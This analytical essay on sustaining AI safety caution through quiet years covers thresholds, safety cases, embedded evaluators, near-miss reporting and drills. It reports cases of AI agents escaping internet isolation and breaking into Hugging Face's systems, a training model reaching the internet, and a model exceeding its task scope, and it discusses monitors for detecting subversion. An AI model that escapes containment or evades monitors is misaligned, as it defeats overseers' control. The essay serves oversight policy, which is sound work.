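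Independent investigation is still new. OpenAI itself wrote both public accounts of the GPT-4o episode, the European Commission still depends heavily on developers' answers, and the Illinois audits do not start until 2028. If transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, investigators will have had many years to become competent, but they will also have to justify their budgets in years when they find nothing serious.

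The last condition is the weakest. A developer that releases an annoying chatbot loses customers. Its staff would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, but they may have less reason to be careful than a pilot does. A pilot who flies carefully protects the aircraft, while a careful AI company may think that a reckless rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway and that waiting would certainly lose it money.

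### Whether a longer wait makes complacency more likely

A longer wait contains more quiet years, but it also contains more incidents that could wake people up. Suppose that a serious, widely noticed AI incident has a 20 percent chance of happening each year, and that three quiet years in a row are enough to make people complacent. The numbers are only illustrative:

| | 4-year wait | 18-year wait |
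| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one serious incident | 59% | 98% |
| Three quiet years in a row at some point | 61% | More than 99% |
| The last three years before arrival all quiet | 51% | 51% |

If each incident fully restores caution, the chance that people are complacent when transformative AI arrives depends only on the last few years before it. A late arrival would then bring more spells of complacency along the way, but the chance of complacency at arrival would be 51 percent, the same as for an early arrival.

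Decisions made during a quiet spell can have lasting effects if people cannot easily undo them. A government that closes a testing agency loses staff who may not return, and a hospital that depends on an AI system cannot stop using it the day after an incident. Over an 18-year wait, a quiet spell long enough to lead to such decisions is almost certain. Gradual cuts would also add up. A safety budget that shrank by 5 percent a year would be at 81 percent of its original level after four years and 40 percent after 18.

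Memory of an incident fades as people leave. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year, about two-thirds of those who lived through the incident will still be there four years later, but only 15 percent after 18 years. Their successors may read a good report about it, but the experiments on experience suggest that a few quiet years of their own could easily outweigh what they have read.

Successful repairs make complacency worse, because developers who learn from each release will remove the common faults first, and these are the ones that remind people of danger. If the yearly chance of a serious incident fell from 20 to 5 percent by the 2040s, the chance of having none in the last three years before transformative AI would rise from 51 to 86 percent. Some of the resulting confidence would be deserved, since the systems would be safer in everyday use. But people would be complacent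 if they extended it to a danger that begins only with the next, more capable system.

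## What keeps caution in force through quiet years

By the 2040s, developers may have repaired most of the faults that remind people of danger. If caution still depends on how worried people feel, it will probably decline too. Companies and governments can instead tie it to something that doesn't change with the public mood, such as a test result or a date. Six devices do this in different ways:

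| Device | What triggers it | Who decides | Main cost | How it erodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | A test result | Usually the developer's leaders | Extra safeguards, later release | The developer moves the threshold or tests less thoroughly |
| Safety case | A request to move to the next stage | The developer or a regulator | Expert time, slower releases | Staff copy the previous case |
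| Embedded evaluators | A standing agreement | The evaluators, within the access they get | Staff time, risk of leaks | Access narrows or contracts lapse |
| Near-miss reporting | Somebody notices a narrow escape | Whoever receives the reports | Analysts, waived penalties | People fear punishment or get no response |
| Exercises | A date | Whoever designs them | Staff time | Scenarios become easy and familiar |
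| Expiring approvals | A date | Whoever grants the renewal | Repeated reviews | Renewal becomes automatic |

### Two containment failures at OpenAI

OpenAI had to use several of these devices in 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations.

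The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, thought this made it too easy to dismiss. He argued that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe, and that every leading developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it. In Dillon's terms, he wanted people to remember the break-in as a disaster that almost happened.

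By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release and was holding back its largest planned training run. A second failure came on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until two and a half hours later. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It also shelved its next planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

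OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have saved little time in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours working out what had happened. The monitors also now stop a run automatically when they detect that a research model has reached the internet. This change looks more useful for quiet years because it doesn't depend on anyone being worried enough to give the order, though someone still has to keep testing the monitors.

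### Capability thresholds

Several developers have written down in advance what they will do if a model shows dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests. Deciding early should help, because no valuable product depends on the decision yet.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards, top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

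On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company still released Astra, with stronger safeguards. Reaching the threshold therefore made it more expensive for OpenAI to continue but did not force it to stop. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the computing overhead during development at 20 percent and predicts longer release cycles.

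This counts in favor of thresholds, because OpenAI applied a burdensome rule that it had written before Astra existed. But the July break-in showed that a threshold based on capability can miss a weaker model in a badly isolated environment. The break-in was mainly the work of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and that was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule about safeguards during development did not apply, because no OpenAI model had yet received a Critical rating.

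A late arrival would make thresholds harder to apply in one respect. In the earlier worked example, each quarterly release gains 3.75 points on Epoch AI's index if the climb takes 4 years, and 0.83 points if it takes 18. If a danger threshold sat in the middle of a six-point band of uncertainty, like the one around GPT-5.5 Pro's score, one or two models would fall within the band on the fast schedule and about seven on the slow one. Each of those models would give the company another chance to decide that the model had not quite reached the threshold.

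A company can avoid a threshold more easily if it can choose among test results. Suppose a model is at the threshold, and each test has an even chance of placing it below. A company that runs three independent tests and accepts the most convenient result has an 88 percent chance of avoiding the threshold. The obvious remedy is to treat an unclear result as a crossing. OpenAI did something similar in August when it warned, before it had enough evidence to be sure, that Astra might reach Critical.

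Small steps also make a developer less likely to pass a threshold between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that one ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, and suggests that a dangerous change could occur over a threefold increase or less.

OpenAI now wants the whole industry to adopt the same thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

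InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce its proposed limits on superintelligence. It adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, which come from internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. That omission would matter more after a long wait, since developers will probably have changed their methods several times by the 2040s.

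The proposal would also allow the limits to change as trust in safety techniques grows, which is reasonable if the trust comes from better evidence. But trust also grows in quiet years when nobody has improved anything, so a shared standard should allow looser limits only after tests produce specified results.

### Safety cases at each stage

Miles Brundage worried that the burden of proof would fall on anyone who urged caution. A safety case puts that burden on the developer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes their use in aviation and nuclear power and suggests that both companies and regulators could use them for AI.

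The developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research is examining four such claims at OpenAI:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim describes a quiet record on a small scale. It provides little reassurance unless the fourth is also true, because monitors that cannot detect subversion would produce a clean record whether or not any subversion occurred. Setting out the argument shows this dependence, so a reviewer can ask for better evidence for the fourth claim even when nothing has gone wrong.

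OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and thinks they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into three stages, described in *Managing frontier AI risk*: isolated research, internal use by staff and possibly use by outside customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think training models to behave well is reliable enough on its own yet. When staff begin ordinary work with a model, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code.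 OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and from then on relies more on the model's own good behavior.

The reviews cover some of the risk that a release-only threshold misses, because a model can do damage before it reaches customers. They also take time, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI has admitted safety cases will slow releases.

The number of reviews could become a problem over a long wait. With two reviews for each model, quarterly releases would require 32 reviews in 4 years and 144 in 18. Reviewers who have approved dozens of similar models may start to copy the last case and change the name. A developer that made only 16 releases in 18 years would need just 32 reviews, with more than a year for each model. Review quality is therefore a reason to use a late arrival to space releases further apart rather than to make more of them.

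### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

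OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organizations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz compares the terms with Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. METR had asked to analyze internal incidents, but its first assessment covers one large training run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

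None of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. They also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved.

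OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of the terms protect the evaluators' independence. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are useful, but they give Apollo much less access than an employee has. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked why outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements when Altman had already publicly promised that access.

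Short contracts are a particular weakness in quiet years. A four-month engagement leaves eight months of the year uncovered, and the company must then decide whether to invite the evaluators back. In November, OpenAI had strong reasons to invite them in, because it had just signed a White House accord that called for independent assessments, and California had filed a lawsuit alleging that the July break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". After five calm years, a manager could let the contracts lapse without anyone noticing.

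Bank supervisors work for the state, so they do not depend on a bank's goodwill. OpenAI, by contrast, chose its evaluators and agreed on the scope of each assessment. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would make them more like bank supervisors. Illinois's annual audits will also continue whether or not a developer thinks it needs them.

### Near-miss reporting

Aviation has had a confidential reporting system for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to pilots at other airlines.

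The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, began collecting safety reports in 1975. Pilots had good reason to distrust the program, because the same agency could suspend their licenses. NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA. Analysts read the report, contact the pilot if they need more detail, and remove anything that could identify the people involved. They warn the authorities about urgent hazards and add selected reports to a public database. If the FAA discovers the mistake another way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

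Suppose the FAA has a 5 percent chance of discovering a mistake that nobody reports. Without the waiver, reporting the mistake would raise the pilot's chance of a penalty from 5 percent to nearly 100, so most pilots would probably stay silent. With the waiver, reporting lowers that chance to almost zero, so a pilot has a selfish reason to report even after years without a crash.

The FAA funds NASA's reporting program and gives up penalties it could otherwise impose. Pilots could stop reporting quickly if NASA ever revealed a pilot's name, or gradually if they saw that nobody acted on their reports.

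NASA, which runs this system, has no airline to protect and cannot punish a pilot, so it has little reason to play down what pilots tell it. The system depends more on that independence than on an unusually good safety culture at NASA, which mishandled foam strikes on its own shuttles.

OpenAI's disclosure policy has some of these features. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the company also searches for incidents itself and investigates failures whether or not they did harm. But if people disagree about publishing an incident, a safety advisory group made up of OpenAI's own leaders decides. An outside body could collect reports from every developer and warn them all about a fault one of them had found, as NASA does for airlines.

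Employees would also need protection, such as a safe way to report to somebody outside the company. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the July break-in, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from talking to evaluators.

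Companies are a harder case than pilots. If prosecutors use a developer's disclosures against it, the developer will want to disclose less. But a waiver broad enough to prevent this could also protect a company that took risks to save money. A reasonable compromise would protect the employee who reports and keep the report out of court, while letting prosecutors use evidence from other sources. Deliberate violations and serious accidents would get no protection, as in aviation.

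### Exercises and expiring approvals

Exercises give a company practice when there are no real incidents. The original version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* included "safety drills" to test how well the company's culture would cope with an emergency. OpenAI also uses groups of its strongest models to attack its research isolation, and METR recently helped it stress-test its monitors.

A company can find weak barriers by attacking the isolation, and it can use drills to test whether people can respond. The September failure suggests that both are necessary, because the monitors raised the alarm long before anybody stopped the run. For a drill, the company could stage an alarm without warning the staff on duty and time their response.

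Exercises also produce evidence in years that would otherwise provide very little. If a company ran realistic drills every quarter for ten years and staff responded correctly in all 40, the zero-failure bound would put their failure rate below about 7 percent. Without drills, that rate would be unknown. The evidence loses value if staff learn the scenarios, so somebody outside the team should write new ones. Reviewers need exercises too, so a developer could occasionally give them a safety case with a deliberate flaw to see whether they find it.

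When an approval expires, the developer has to stop using the system until somebody reviews it again. Expiring approvals therefore continue to require attention after people have stopped worrying, whereas a permanent approval lets a neglected system stay in use.

AI developers have so far adopted only a milder version. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities, or if connecting the model to new systems increases the risk. These triggers are sensible, but the model can stay in use if OpenAI decides that its report needs no update.

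Reviews held every six months would happen 8 times in 4 years and 36 times in 18. By the thirtieth, people may assume the approval will be renewed, especially if an interruption would harm hospitals or banks. An expiry date is credible only if users have a fallback, so regulators would also need to keep adoption reversible. Requiring new evidence at each renewal, such as the results of recent drills, would also help, because another six months without an accident would then not be enough to justify renewal.

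### Anthropic's changed pledge

All these devices can fail if a company finds them too expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It promised instead to publish safety plans and risk reports.

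The AI publication Transformer covered the change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". A pledge to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and the new condition removes the obligation in that situation. In a close race, two companies could both continue even though each would be willing to pause if the other did. That problem could get worse over a long wait if more companies caught up with the leaders.

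The change can still be defended. If Anthropic would have broken its old pledge under pressure, other people were better off learning this in February than during an emergency. Governments could then stop relying on a promise the company no longer thought it could keep.

Anthropic later slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company announced a training delay on 30 November. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, though it can use the model for safety research during that time.

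The blogger is unimpressed, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start and which research counts as safety work. But the blogger believes the delay was real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Laws against misleading investors may therefore provide a modest check on companies' safety claims even when regulators have lost interest in AI.

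Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach developers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a company that used up its willingness to be cautious in the early quiet years could have none left when delay would help most. The measures that sustain caution should require few resources until a test or a near miss triggers a stronger response.

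A law could remove the competitive reason for dropping a pledge, at least among companies in the same country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would limit how fast AI could improve itself and require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. TechTrenches reports that he wants every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. A voluntary body would be quicker to set up, but a company could leave it, just as it could abandon its own pledge. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes the three companies' plan for such a body, a standards organization without government oversight.

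In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that competition will raise standards enough. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's good practices in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages them to race toward superintelligence, and that its own standards are still far too low. He acknowledges that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it.

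### What a turbulent year can show

Anthropic dropped its pledge before any AI catastrophe had occurred. Competition explains the change at least as well as complacency does, since Anthropic gave it as the reason and made it part of the new condition. But the two are hard to separate. A company that had just lived through a disaster would probably care less about falling behind, so quiet years can make a competitive argument more persuasive even if no one's estimate of the danger changes.

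OpenAI tightened its controls after incidents that outsiders could see. It paused training in August and September, rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and described its stage reviews in November, all within about four months of the July break-in. This response would be likely whether thresholds and reviews work at any time or only after a scare, so the events of 2026 provide almost no evidence about which is true.

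Anthropic's November delay is not clearly better evidence. The company said it decided on the delay independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom, but Amodei had given the July break-in as one of his two reasons for slowing down in general. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which would also be less pressing in a quiet decade of slow progress.

The embedded evaluators are a less encouraging case. The narrower agreements came only two months after Altman's pledge, while public attention was still high. OpenAI may simply need time to work out how outsiders can handle its secrets safely. If so, later agreements should give evaluators more access.

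Outsiders could learn more if companies published how often their reviewers reject a model. If a tenth of models deserved rejection and the reviewers were competent, the chance of 30 approvals in a row would be about 4 percent. A rejection in a year without any public incident would be much better evidence that the reviews work than anything that happened in 2026. An earlier sign could come in 2027, when Apollo's four months end and OpenAI has to decide whether to invite it back.
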